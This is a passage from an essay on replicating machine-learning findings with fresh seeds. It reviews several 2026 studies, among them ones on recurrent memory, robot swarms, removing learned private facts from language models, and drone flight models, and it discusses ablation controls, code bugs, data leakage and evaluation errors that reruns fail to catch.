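The fresh runs also support the claim about geometry itself. In an earlier experiment on six seeds, Mo fixed the radii and found that a ratio of 8 instead of 1 raised the noisy error by 0.639 radians. In the new cohort, the increase is 0.666 radians. The covariance objective achieves most of the possible reduction in error, but its networks still have an error 0.050 radians higher than those with equal circles.

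Another experiment tested whether the best geometry depends on the noise, using four or eight angles. Under the theory, when some circles receive more noise than others, each squared radius should be proportional to the square root of the noise variance on that circle. For each number of angles, Mo trained sixteen pairs of networks, with one network in each pair trained towards this unequal geometry and the other towards equal circles. With four angles and unequal noise, the unequal geometry lowered the mean squared error by 0.0061 (interval 0.0055 to 0.0067). When he tested the same networks with equal noise, the unequal geometry's error was 0.0142 higher than that of the equal circles. The ranking also reversed with eight angles. If one group of networks had simply trained better, it would probably have stayed ahead under both kinds of noise.

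### Confirmed: a better way into memory

A memory can also lose information that enters it in a poor direction. *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (Lee, 2026) studied this in a simple linear system. Fixed random weights update the system's main list of 32 numbers, which passes information to a separate store of 16 numbers over 24 steps. Training adjusts only a simple readout from the store and the direction in which an input enters the list.

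A formula gives the direction that gets the most information into the store for an input that arrives at a given step. Lee asked whether training on a two-choice task, without access to the formula, would find this direction. If so, training should find one direction when the task concerns an input at step 0 and a different one when it concerns an input at step 12.

In the first test, each trained direction worked better for its own step than the direction trained for the other step in all sixteen random draws of the fixed weights. Lee had already run shorter versions of the experiment on those draws and seen summaries of the results. The numerical thresholds had not changed, but Lee describes the test as a validation planned in advance rather than a blind one.

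Lee therefore repeated the design on sixteen unused draws, after checking their seeds against those of earlier experiments and recording the code hashes. The first attempt produced no results. The software required proof that each integrity check could detect a failure, but the check for reused seeds could do so only on draws 0 to 15. On the new draws, 16 to 31, the software therefore marked every part of the experiment invalid and discarded it before saving any scores. Lee corrected the check, tested the correction only on old draws, and decided in advance that a second invalid attempt would end the study.

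The second attempt was valid, and the trained directions again matched their own steps in 16 of 16 draws. They typically captured about 99.9% of the information that the best direction would have. Lee counts the 320 training runs as 16 independent units, because each draw supplied two related kinds of fixed weights, two tasks and five optimizer seeds.

The result is firm but narrow. The direction given by the formula is mathematically the best solution to the training task, so the experiment tests only whether training reaches it in a limited number of steps. Lee also used a linear system and did not train its recurrent weights.

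### Confirmed: robots that predict the same future

*One Future, Every Robot* (Gazzaev, Gavrilov and Muravyov, 2026) studied simulated swarms in which each robot sees only its own surroundings and receives short messages from its neighbours. Each robot uses this information to predict what the whole swarm will do next. In one arm, the robots learned to predict an already trained network's compressed description of the swarm's future. In the other, they learned to reconstruct future positions and velocities directly. No training objective rewarded the robots for agreeing with each other.

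After an initial cohort of five seeds, Gazzaev and colleagues generated new data and trained both arms from twelve new seeds, keeping the same architecture, measures and types of test. On all twelve seeds, in each of four kinds of test, robots that predicted the compressed description were more accurate and agreed more closely with one another. The exact two-sided p-value for a unanimous result is 0.0005. Their prediction error was 28% lower on swarms like those in training and 64 to 76% lower on larger swarms or different communication networks. The gain in accuracy matters because robots could also agree perfectly by all making the same useless prediction.

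All twelve seeds used the same trained encoder, the network that converts each robot's observations into numbers, so the main rerun can't show whether the result depends on that encoder. In a separate experiment, Gazzaev and colleagues trained encoders from eight seeds by each of two methods, keeping the data and the starting weights of the later stage fixed. The compressed description gave better accuracy for all eight seeds with both methods.

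The advantage was less uniform when the robots acted on their predictions. In simulated flight, a combined score for task performance, connectivity and avoiding collisions was 5.3% higher on average, but improved on only 12 of 16 seeds. Better prediction seems to have helped, but less than one might expect from the accuracy results.

### Confirmed in part: removing a memory but keeping the refusals

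A company might train a language model on private facts, then train it to refuse questions about them, and later have to delete the facts. The obvious method is to record how the weights changed when the model learned the facts, and subtract that change. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, argues that this leaves errors because the later safety training has altered the effect of the original change. The proposed edit subtracts a correction as well:

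new weights = final weights − *λ* × memory change − *γ* × correction

Sweeney estimates the correction by repeating the safety training once from a model with the memory change reversed, then comparing the two end points. Sweeney sets *λ* and *γ* using a validation set. The main score is 0 if the edited model refuses questions no better than before the edit, and 1 if it refuses as well as a model that had the same safety training but never learned the facts.

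Sweeney first ran twenty trials on each of three small models, then locked the protocol and ran new trials with unused seeds and secrets. The fresh cohort also included a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The table shows how much the two-part edit improved the refusal score over simple subtraction:

| Model | First trials | Fresh trials | Fresh trials with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.438 | 0.402 | 20 of 20 |
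| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.347 | 0.323 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.334 | 0.235 | 20 of 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Not tested | 0.354 | 10 of 10 |

All 70 fresh trials favoured the new edit. Sweeney changed the planned number of trials along the way and documented each change before running the extra trials. Because every trial agreed, these changes could hardly have affected the direction of the result. Trials that share a data seed may resemble one another, so Sweeney also averaged them within 20 groups. All 20 averages were positive, which gives a one-sided p-value of about one in a million.

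That p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It assumes that either method was equally likely to win, but the new edit had an advantage because its settings were selected on the validation set from 24 combinations of *λ* and *γ*, including the four available to simple subtraction. On the first set of trials, Sweeney also gave a more restricted version of the edit 24 candidates, and the full version still won all 60 comparisons. The larger number of candidates therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain, and the size of the gain is more informative than the p-value.

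The size of the gains replicated less well than their direction. On the Llama model, the gain fell by about 30%, and its new interval (0.202 to 0.270) lies below the old one (0.289 to 0.379). The gains on the two smaller Qwen models also fell, but chance could easily explain this. Selection on the first trials may explain part of the drop, but different secrets or seeds could also have contributed.

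On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the *γ* chosen on the validation set was +2.0 in 14 of the first 20 trials and −0.5 in the other six. In the 20 fresh trials, it was +2.0 in seven and −0.5 in 13, so a claim that this model needs a positive *γ* would have failed. But the two cohorts may not differ, because an exact test comparing them gives p = 0.06 and the 40 trials together split almost evenly. Sweeney concludes that the best setting depends on the individual trial rather than on the size of the model.

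### Not confirmed: a training signal for a card game

GuanDan is a card game in which two teams of two play a series of rounds to decide a match. In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained networks by having them play against themselves. The standard training signal combines the levels a team gained in a round with the final result of the match. The researchers added a third part, the change in the team's predicted chance of winning.

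On held-out matches, Zou and colleagues confirmed that the same gain in a round can mean different things at different stages of a match, which gave them good reason to expect the new signal to help. They then trained networks from five seeds, both without the signal and with it at two strengths. They scored each network against the common starting network by playing pairs of matches with the teams swapped. Two wins counted as +1, one win as 0 and two losses as −1.

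The weaker signal gave the better average result, a gain of 0.034, and helped on three of the five seeds. Zou and colleagues froze this choice and registered a test on five new seeds, with 1,000 new pairs of matches for scoring:

| Seeds | Mean effect of the signal | 95% interval | Seeds with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.034 | −0.080 to 0.147 | 3 of 5 |
| 6 to 10 | −0.056 | −0.083 to −0.030 | 0 of 5 |
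| All ten | −0.030 | −0.084 to 0.025 | 3 of 10 |

None of the fresh seeds showed a gain, and the whole interval for that cohort is below zero, so it is evidence against the claimed gain. The pooled interval includes zero, but it is calculated partly from the runs that led the researchers to choose this version of the signal.

The evidence that the signal does harm is weaker than the second row suggests. The five fresh effects had a standard deviation of about 0.02. When Zou and colleagues played the first five pairs of networks against each other on 500 new pairs of matches, the standard deviation was about 0.11. If that is closer to the true spread, a mean of −0.056 over five seeds is only about one standard error below zero. The fresh seeds make a reliable benefit doubtful but don't establish that the signal usually makes play worse.

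The first gain seems to have come partly from noisy scoring. In those direct matches, the average effect for seeds 1 to 5 was −0.006 instead of 0.034. The pooled figure of −0.030 also implies a value near zero for these seeds, because averaging 0.034 and −0.056 would give −0.011.

Even so, the chosen network from seed 1, trained with the signal, was clearly better than its partner trained without it. In 1,000 further pairs of matches, it beat its partner by 0.143 (interval 0.103 to 0.183), which corresponds to winning about 57% of individual matches.

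Zou and colleagues investigated why the signal helped on some seeds and hurt on others. Predictor drift, checkpoint choice and training length did not explain the pattern.

### Not confirmed: explanations with too little to measure

A rerun can also fail its registered rule because the new networks provide too little data. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studies models that read simulated records of office work and flag unusual days. An explanation names a few internal features that are especially active on days of misconduct. Angdembay tests it by removing those features and comparing the effect with that of a control edit, which changes the network in a similar way but preserves the features.

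The comparison depends on how similarity is measured. One could give every neuron's change equal weight or measure each change relative to the neuron's usual activity. Angdembay claims that a small, carefully chosen change to this measure can erase the apparent effect of the features. The tipping radius is the size of the change needed, and a small radius means the result is fragile.

For a detector trained from seed 42, a first sample of days gave an inconsistent result because most days were not fragile. Angdembay then narrowed the claim to days with a measurable effect, and a second sample supported the narrower claim. Angdembay next retrained the detector from seeds 43, 44 and 45 and repeated the test on the same 600 days. The registered test required at least ten days with a measurable effect under each of two standard measures of similarity, and a median tipping radius of at most 0.5.

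| Detector | Days with a valid control | Days with a measurable effect | Median tipping radius | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 43 | 67 | 4 and 3 | Too few days | Uninformative |
| Seed 44 | 73 | 13 and 11 | 0.17 and 0.15 | Replicated |
| Seed 45 | 64 | 8 and 9 | 0.09 and 0.08 | Uninformative |

One of the three seeds replicated the result, but the other two did not contradict it. The few measurable days from seed 45 were more fragile than those from seed 44. If the share of measurable days stayed the same, a new test would need about 750 days for seed 45 and 2,000 for seed 43 to reach the minimum of ten measurable days. Training more seeds would not give these two detectors enough of them.

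The uninformative tests do provide three counterexamples to a different claim, that this kind of explanation can usually be tested. The original detector had allowed a valid control on 196 of the 600 days, about three times as many as any of the retrained detectors.

Detectors built on two other language models had the same problem. With a Llama model, a valid control was possible on only three days, and with a Gemma model, the effect was measurable on at most two. The Gemma result came closest to contrary evidence, because erasing its average effect required a much larger change of measure, but the effect was so small that this evidence is weak. By contrast, two detectors trained on records of real computer use, from seeds 42 and 43, passed the test.

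### Not confirmed: a drone and its test flights

In the nano-quadrotor study mentioned earlier, Shulman examined a possible flaw in how researchers test models of flight. If they cut recordings of a small drone into short windows and divide the windows at random between training and test data, both sets can contain parts of the same flight. Shulman wanted to know how much this makes a model's predictions look better than they are.

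The first experiment, on ten seeds whose results Shulman had inspected, showed a large advantage for models that had seen the test flights. An independent review found several other possible explanations. The two arms had different amounts of training data, some of the data used to decide when to stop training came from the test flights, and Shulman had added seeds after seeing results. The scoring also dropped predictions that went completely wrong, so a model could score better by failing completely on the hardest cases.

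The test of the proposed mechanism also had a flaw. When Shulman removed the drone's absolute position from the input, the change took out information about where the drone was supposed to go as well. The advantage had seemed to disappear after this change, which suggested that the models had learned to recognize places in the room.

Shulman redesigned the experiment and fixed the design before running seeds 100 to 119. Each arm now had 16,000 training windows, 12,000 of which were the same in both. In one arm, the other 4,000 came from the test flights. Both arms used the same validation data, and failed predictions counted as errors of two metres. The test covered 26 complete flights, with 50 starting points in each. The finding would be confirmed only if the models trained on windows from the test flights had at least 10% lower error than the others when predicting position one second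 ahead, and the entire 95% interval for the difference was below zero.

The average error was 12.1% lower, 0.262 metres instead of 0.299. The interval for the difference ran from −0.0735 to 0.0011 metres, so the test failed because the interval extended about a millimetre past zero. Models that had seen the test flights also did better half a second and two seconds ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. But the rules had named one second as the only main endpoint, and Shulman reports the result as negative.

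The average error was lower on all twenty training seeds, by between 0.4% and 18.7%, but the finding failed as a claim about flights in general. Differences between flights accounted for 95.9% of the variance of the mean, so even unlimited seeds would have removed only about 4% of it. If the claim had covered only these 26 flights, the interval would have run from about −0.044 to −0.029, and the finding would have passed.

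A single recording, in which the drone performed a special test manoeuvre, accounted for about 40% of the average difference. The twelve flights in a three-lobed pattern, the largest group, showed almost no difference.

The corrected scoring also changed the result. If Shulman had continued to drop failed predictions, the interval would have run from −0.073 to −0.010 and the finding would have passed, even though only about 0.1% to 0.2% of predictions failed.

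The earlier explanation, that the models benefit from having seen the same flight because they recognize places in the room, held up less well than the main claim. With an improved input that left out absolute position but kept the drone's distance from its target, seeing the test flights still lowered the error by 16.8%, so the models don't need to recognize places to get this benefit.

### What separates the outcomes

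The reruns differed in how much they renewed and in what they counted as an independent unit:

| Study | New in the rerun | Carried over | Independent fresh units | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo | Seeds, training and test sequences | Architecture and settings | 20 sets of networks | Confirmed |
| Lee | Fixed weights and seeds | Design and thresholds | 16 draws | Confirmed |
| Gazzaev and colleagues | Data and later-stage seeds | Trained encoder | 12 seeds | Confirmed |
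| Sweeney | Seeds and secrets; one added model | Three pretrained models | 20 groups of trials | Confirmed in part |
| Zou and colleagues | Seeds and scoring matches | Starting network and predictor | 5 pairs | Contrary evidence |
| Angdembay | Training seeds and features | The 600 days | 3 detectors | One replicated, two uninformative |
| Shulman | Seeds and a corrected design | Collection of flights | 20 seeds, 26 flights | Inconclusive |

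These outcomes don't give a success rate for machine learning research. The studies are not a representative sample, they made very different kinds of claims, and all the researchers were testing their own findings. Failed reruns may also be less likely to be published.

The findings that held up on fresh seeds were mostly large compared with the variation between runs. Mo's main effect was about 41 times the standard deviation of its paired differences. In the first GuanDan cohort, the average gain was less than a quarter of the standard deviation. If the true gain and spread had matched those in that cohort, detecting the effect with 80% power would have taken about 160 pairs of runs, so five new pairs had little chance of confirming it.

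Narrower claims were less likely to replicate, even in studies whose main finding held. Mo's fresh runs contradicted the idea that noise training had no downside, and Sweeney's changed the size of one effect and the usual sign of a setting. These details had appeared in the first cohorts, but the measurements were too imprecise to settle them.

The next steps differ for the three findings that were not confirmed. Zou and colleagues have little reason to keep using their training signal in its present form. Angdembay needs more days on which the retrained detectors show a measurable effect, and Shulman needs more flights.

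## What can still be wrong after a successful replication?

A rerun on fresh seeds keeps the rest of the setup the same, including the task, the architecture, the scoring code and the controls. When an effect recurs in ten fresh runs, it probably comes from that setup rather than from chance in a few networks. But a mistake in the setup recurs too, and each new run makes the wrong result look more reliable.

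### An ablation that damages the whole network

In the angle example, removing the plane that holds the ring added an average of 11 degrees more error than removing a random plane, and nine of the ten fresh networks showed the effect. This could happen even if the networks don't keep the heading on the ring. Suppose the ring's plane accounts for 60% of the variance of the hidden state. A random plane in 128 dimensions accounts for 2/128 of it on average, or about 1.6%. Removing the ring's plane would then move the hidden state about six times as far, which might disrupt the whole network regardless of what the plane contained. Every network trained this way would probably have such a plane, so ten more seeds would give much the same 11 degrees with an even smaller p-value.

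A size-matched control moves the hidden state equally far, but in directions outside the ring's plane. If this added 10 degrees more error than removing a random plane, only 1 of the 11 degrees would be specific to the ring. If it added 1 degree, the size of the move would explain very little of the error. The ring explanation predicts a low figure, because a state pushed off a slow ring tends to return to it. The researcher can run this control on the ten saved networks without any new training.

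Kousar and Zia (2026) applied such a control to image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They ablated one block at a time by replacing its output with its average over a set of images. For comparison, they shuffled the channels of the resulting change, which kept its size and location but meant it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real ablation lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled version lowered it by almost the same amount, with a 90% interval for the difference from −0.044 to 0.016 points.

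The shuffled control can detect a real contribution. In DeiT-Small, a classifier of a different design, the real ablation was up to 4.2 points worse than the shuffled one. Removing all the MambaVision blocks of one type together also did far more damage than shuffled changes of equal size, so the blocks carry information that the single-block test misses. Only one trained network was available for each model size, but extra seeds could not have separated the effect of a change's size from the effect of its content.

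*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of language models, adds a similar check that takes little extra work. It also ablates a direction that had failed an earlier test. If removing that direction changed the model's behaviour too, the ablation would probably be disturbing the model in some general way.

### Mistakes that every run repeats

Ablation code can remove the wrong thing. In a transformer, each attention head in a layer produces its own output, and a final step mixes these outputs. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that was meant to switch off one head but zeroed part of the layer's output after the mixing, which removes a bit of every head. On GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, the faulty and corrected versions gave almost unrelated scores for how much each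 head matters (correlation 0.057) and shared none of their top five heads. The scores were just as unrelated on a second model. A registered replication that froze the faulty code and ran it on ten new seeds would have reproduced its errors.

In *Contract-Explicit Evaluation* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026), a confirmation on fresh seeds failed to catch an arithmetic error. The paper studied programs that find relations between people, places and other entities in documents. The ranking of such programs can change with the answer key or scoring rule, so Lu and colleagues trained a small network, the "reader", to combine several scores into one ranking. They registered their criteria and ran five new seeds, but later found that their code had calculated the reference ranking from the wrong difference. Before the correction, the reader's agreement with the reference ranking was 0.39 higher than that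 of simple averaging (95% interval 0.10 to 0.71). Correcting the error reduced this advantage to 0.115 (−0.190 to 0.381), and they retracted the claim.

Their fresh seeds also changed very little about the experiment, because all five readers used the same 498 documents and the same saved predictions. On the main comparisons, all five gave identical results. One of those comparisons counted false ties, in which a method calls two programs equal although one is ahead under both of the scoring choices compared. The reader made 7 false ties in 44 cases, while the best fixed method that also declared ties made 13. This met the registered criterion for false ties, but the reader failed two other criteria and met only part of a fourth. The identical results show that the random start of the reader's training hardly matters here, but not what would happen with another 498 documents. Lu and colleagues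 state this limit explicitly.

Retraining with new seeds doesn't fix data leakage either. In Shulman's drone study, every retrained model would have had the same advantage because parts of the test flights were in the training data. New seeds also don't remove the bias in a shared test set that has already influenced the researchers' choices.

Repeated runs can agree on a misleading result because they share a faulty test, even when other measurements look excellent. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reimplemented LeWorldModel, a network that predicts how actions will change a scene and uses the predictions to plan. Its task was to move a dot to a goal in an area with two rooms joined by a door. To save computing time, Singh first tested planning in a 32-pixel imitation of the rooms, where three training runs all did worse than random moves. A simple readout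 still recovered the dot's position almost perfectly, because that check used the original images. The planning test was faulty because, in the network's internal representation, the imitation images were about 25 times as far from the training images as the training images were from one another.

Some errors come from the simulator that produces the training data. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, found that a stationary charge in one of their simulators was pushed by its own electric field, and that a moving charge slowed down for no physical reason. Networks trained on that data would have learned a drag that doesn't exist, whatever their seeds. Wang and colleagues caught the fault because they required each simulator to pass conservation tests over 50,000 steps before training any network.

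### A strong effect on one checkpoint

Singh also tested a proposed weakness of planners like LeWorldModel, which choose actions that bring the predicted internal state close to the goal's internal state. When the goal is just behind a wall, the current internal state may already be close to the goal's, even though the dot has to move away from the goal to reach the door. If these planners have this weakness, goals in the other room should be harder to reach than equally distant goals in the same room.

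The design was careful. Singh matched 110 pairs of goals by distance, with a median difference of 0.02 units in an arena about 192 units across, and published the list of test episodes and the decision rule before running any. A program that knew the true positions could reach every goal within the time limit. The first network did much better in the same room, with a p-value of 3.4 in 100 million:

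| Network and test | Same room | Other room | Difference in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier network, as registered | 79.1% | 40.0% | 39.1 (27.2 to 51.0) | 0.000000034 |
| Earlier network, corrected action scale | 74.5% | 61.8% | 12.7 (0.5 to 24.9) | 0.054 |
| Later network, corrected action scale | 14.5% | 20.9% | −6.4 (−16.4 to 3.7) | 0.25 |

The first two rows use the same trained network and the same episodes. In the original test, the planner had given the network its actions on the wrong scale, and correcting this removed two-thirds of the difference. Ten new networks tested with the wrong scale might well have shown the same inflated advantage.

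The last row comes from a network trained with a corrected data pipeline and several other changed settings. The estimate changed sign, but Singh doesn't treat this as a reversal because the interval includes zero. The interval does rule out the 20-point advantage that the experiment was designed to detect. But this network reached only 17.7% of the goals overall, which could hide a real difference. Every network used a single seed, so nobody knows how much the result would vary across seeds with the same recipe. The tiny p-value applies only to one network tested in one way.

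### When the effect holds and the explanation does not

Huang ranks claims about a component from weakest to strongest: it correlates with a behaviour, contains information about the behaviour, affects it when removed, contributes to it specifically, or has a known role in the mechanism. Replicating a result at one level doesn't establish the claim at the next level.

After correcting the ablation code, Huang selected the five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered most for copying a word from earlier in a sequence. On held-out sequences, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, against 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. None of 1,000 random sets matched the five, so the effect replicated well. But the heads may not be specialized for copying. Removing them also hurt arithmetic, and the extra damage to copying, compared with arithmetic, was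 not clearly greater than for random heads (p = 0.078). The evidence was weaker in a larger, preregistered rerun (p = 0.274). This difference was clear in a second, smaller model, so the heads selected there may be more specialized.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* distinguishes the information a network contains from the information it uses. Its networks compress pictures of a two-dimensional fluid into a list of numbers, and many also turn the list back into a picture. In exploratory work, the study found a direction in the list that tracked how the flow's energy is divided between large and small swirls (its spectral shape), with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. But pushing the list along this direction barely changed the picture. An untrained network gave a correlation of 0.96, so the readout would have replicated on almost any seed without showing that training had produced anything.

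The first of its three registered studies tested a similar explanation on sealed data. A network trained to predict real fluid motion revealed the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly it swirls, better than an untrained network did. Someone might conclude that predicting the flow had taught the network physics. The comparison networks don't support this:

| Training | Variance in enstrophy explained by a linear readout |
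|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Predicting real fluid motion | 93% |
| Predicting invented, non-physical motion | 96% |
| Single pictures, with no motion at all | 97% |

The gain over an untrained network is real, but a network can achieve it without learning the laws of fluid motion. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the invented motion was easier to predict and the single-picture network saw extra variations of its images.

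The second study tested the claim that a common training penalty makes enstrophy less prominent in the network's main directions. The registered rule required a correlation to drop by at least 0.20 for each of two kinds of output. With new seeds, the drops were 0.338 and 0.149, so the claim failed in part. The exploratory seeds would have passed on the same sealed data, with a drop of 0.262 instead of 0.149. Using new seeds revealed that the result depended on the seeds, but it couldn't show why the correlation dropped. The penalty also made the reconstructed pictures about 25 times less accurate, which might explain some of the drop, and more seeds would only measure the combined effect more precisely.

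### What an explanation has to predict

Several explanations can fit the same results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that small networks contained many different circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and that each circuit had more than one valid interpretation. All of them met strict causal criteria. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations that fit equally well can still predict different results on new data. The most useful tests are therefore those where the predictions differ.

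The ring has at least one serious rival. The network might store the starting heading and the total turn in other parts of the hidden state, and recalculate the heading from them at every step. The plot would still show a ring, but the ring would not be the memory. These tests could help to tell the explanations apart:

| Test | The ring is the memory | The ring is recalculated | The intervention only does damage |
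|---|---|---|---|
| Push the state a quarter of the way round | Answer shifts by about 90 degrees | Shift soon disappears | Errors in no consistent direction |
| Push it equally far the other way | Answer shifts by about −90 degrees | Shift soon disappears | Errors in no consistent direction |
| Copy in the ring position from another sequence | Answer follows the other sequence | Answer follows its own sequence | Errors unrelated to either sequence |

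Pushing in both directions matters because damage to the network can mimic a one-way result. If a disturbed network tends to answer too high, a forward push may seem to work, but a backward push will tend to raise the answer too. The researcher can also make a prediction without intervening. If the ring is the memory, each heading should drift towards a nearby resting point, measured beforehand, when sequences are much longer than those in training.

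The third study in *Readable Is Not Steerable* applied several such tests to a design meant to make properties controllable. The network could pass the overall strength of the flow to its output only through a small code of eight numbers. Its other route carried a distorted copy of the spectral shape. The study looked for "dials", directions in the code that change one property in proportion to the push, both up and down, with little effect on the other. The new picture also had to remain realistic, and feeding it back into the network had to recover the push. A frozen script opened two sealed test sets once:

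| Networks | Strength dial | Shape dial |
|---|---|---|
| Final design, fresh seeds | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Same design with an undistorted copy of the shape | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Untrained | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The registered criterion was success on both dials in at least four of five networks. Only three networks met it, so the design partly succeeded. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The middle row is the most informative about the mechanism. It suggests that the network uses the code for shape when the other route becomes less reliable.

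Wang and colleagues built some physical structure into small networks that learn to simulate charged particles and fluids, then tested them under changed physical laws. They specified how a quantity such as charge enters the equations, and the networks learned the rest. If that structure is what allows a network to handle a new value, the network should follow the new law when the sign of the charge flips. A network without the structure should continue to apply the law it was trained on. In two electromagnetic systems, the structured networks followed the new law on all ten seeds. Ordinary networks of similar size did so on two seeds in one system and four in the other.

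If the explanation is right, networks should also fail for quantities whose role in the equations the researchers did not specify. In three such tests, the errors rose by factors of about 7, 111 and a billion, though the factor of 7 fell short of the registered minimum of 10. Networks that received the missing information succeeded in all three tests, so the changed laws were learnable.

### A record of changed verdicts

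Wang and colleagues require ten seeds and newly generated data for their headline results, because networks trained from different seeds on one data set share that data set's peculiarities. They also publish a list of conclusions that later tests overturned. For example, in tests with three seeds, larger ordinary networks seemed competent under the original law but still failed when the charge changed sign. With ten seeds and fresh data, one of the two sizes that had seemed competent fell below the required reliability under the original law, so the result became inconclusive.

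An effect can replicate even when its explanation is wrong. In some long simulations, the energy error grew unusually large, and Wang and colleagues had attributed this to particles passing close to each other. A direct test found a correlation in the opposite direction, and including 67 times as many close encounters in the training data made no difference. The large errors recurred, but repeating the original measurement on more seeds would not have revealed that the proposed cause was wrong.

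The list also includes a mistaken explanation from an early draft. Two of nine fits to fresh data narrowly missed a strict registered threshold, and the researchers first dismissed the failure as a software bug. They then found that the code was right and restored the negative result. Readers can't know whether such a list is complete, but it does show which kinds of error the group's checks can find.

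### Does the protocol give false assurance?

A critic might say that registered seeds, sealed data and a tiny p-value show only that a measurement recurs, but can be mistaken for proof of a mechanism. Singh's experiment supports this worry, because one wrong setting produced most of the effect despite matched goals, a power calculation and a committed list of episodes. The protocol can also take resources from better tests. A team that spends its whole budget on ten training runs may not look for the size-matched control that would have changed its conclusion.

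One can reply that the protocol is useful because its question is narrow. A failure is easier to explain when only the seeds are new, and a success gives later researchers a stable effect to investigate. This is persuasive as long as the claim is equally narrow. *Readable Is Not Steerable* limits its conclusions to one simulator of two-dimensional flow at 64 × 64 resolution and one small family of networks. It also fixed the wording of its partial verdict in advance, so a result of three in five could not be reported as a general success.

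A claim deserves less credit if its scope is narrowed after the results are known. Lu and colleagues listed in advance some outcomes that would refute their claims. One was any fixed method making significantly fewer false ties than their reader. A simple median rule made none, while the reader made seven (p = 0.016). They report that the condition was met as written, but argue that they had meant to include only methods that declare ties when uncertain. That may well be true, and they left the original wording in place for readers to judge. But the registered claim still failed, and the narrower one would need a new test.

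### Which replication addresses which gap?

More seeds are the right next step only when variation between runs is the main doubt. Other doubts call for changing a different part of the study:

| Remaining doubt | What to change | In the angle example |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention causes general damage | The control | Equal-sized shifts outside the ring |
| The code measures the wrong thing | The code | A second ablation program, written from the description |
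| The data are leaked or unusual | The data | New recordings, kept whole when dividing training from test data |
| The mechanism is particular to one task | The task | Remembering two angles, or a position on a line |
| It depends on the architecture | The architecture | Another kind of recurrent network |
| It occurs only in small networks | The scale | 1,024 hidden units instead of 128, with several seeds |
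| One group's unstated choices produce it | The research team | Another group working from the paper |

Testing a method on new data can quickly reveal its limits. When Lu and colleagues applied their method to a second document collection, it agreed with the revised answer key on about 27% of the disputed comparisons, compared with 26% for simple averaging. They attribute this to the answer keys contradicting each other rather than measuring the same thing in different ways. They could not have reached that conclusion by running more seeds on the first 498 documents.

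A criterion based on location rarely carries over to a new architecture. A failed replication may also have more than one cause, as in Singh's later network, which differed from the earlier one in several settings. Changing one setting at a time, where the budget allows, helps separate the causes. The same applies to scale, because we learn little about the mechanism from a larger network that learns the task poorly.

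A replication is most independent when the new team writes its own code. Singh worked from the LeWorldModel paper and its published code instead of rerunning the training script, and found four data-processing conventions that were not in any configuration file. One determined how the network received its actions. Correcting all four reduced the prediction error on held-out data by a factor of 36. A rerun would have followed the same conventions without showing that the result depended on them.

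New code can introduce bugs, so Singh also ran the original team's released network through the new test program. The network reached 84% of goals with the settings in the published code, close to the reported 87%, but 14% with the settings described in the paper's appendix.
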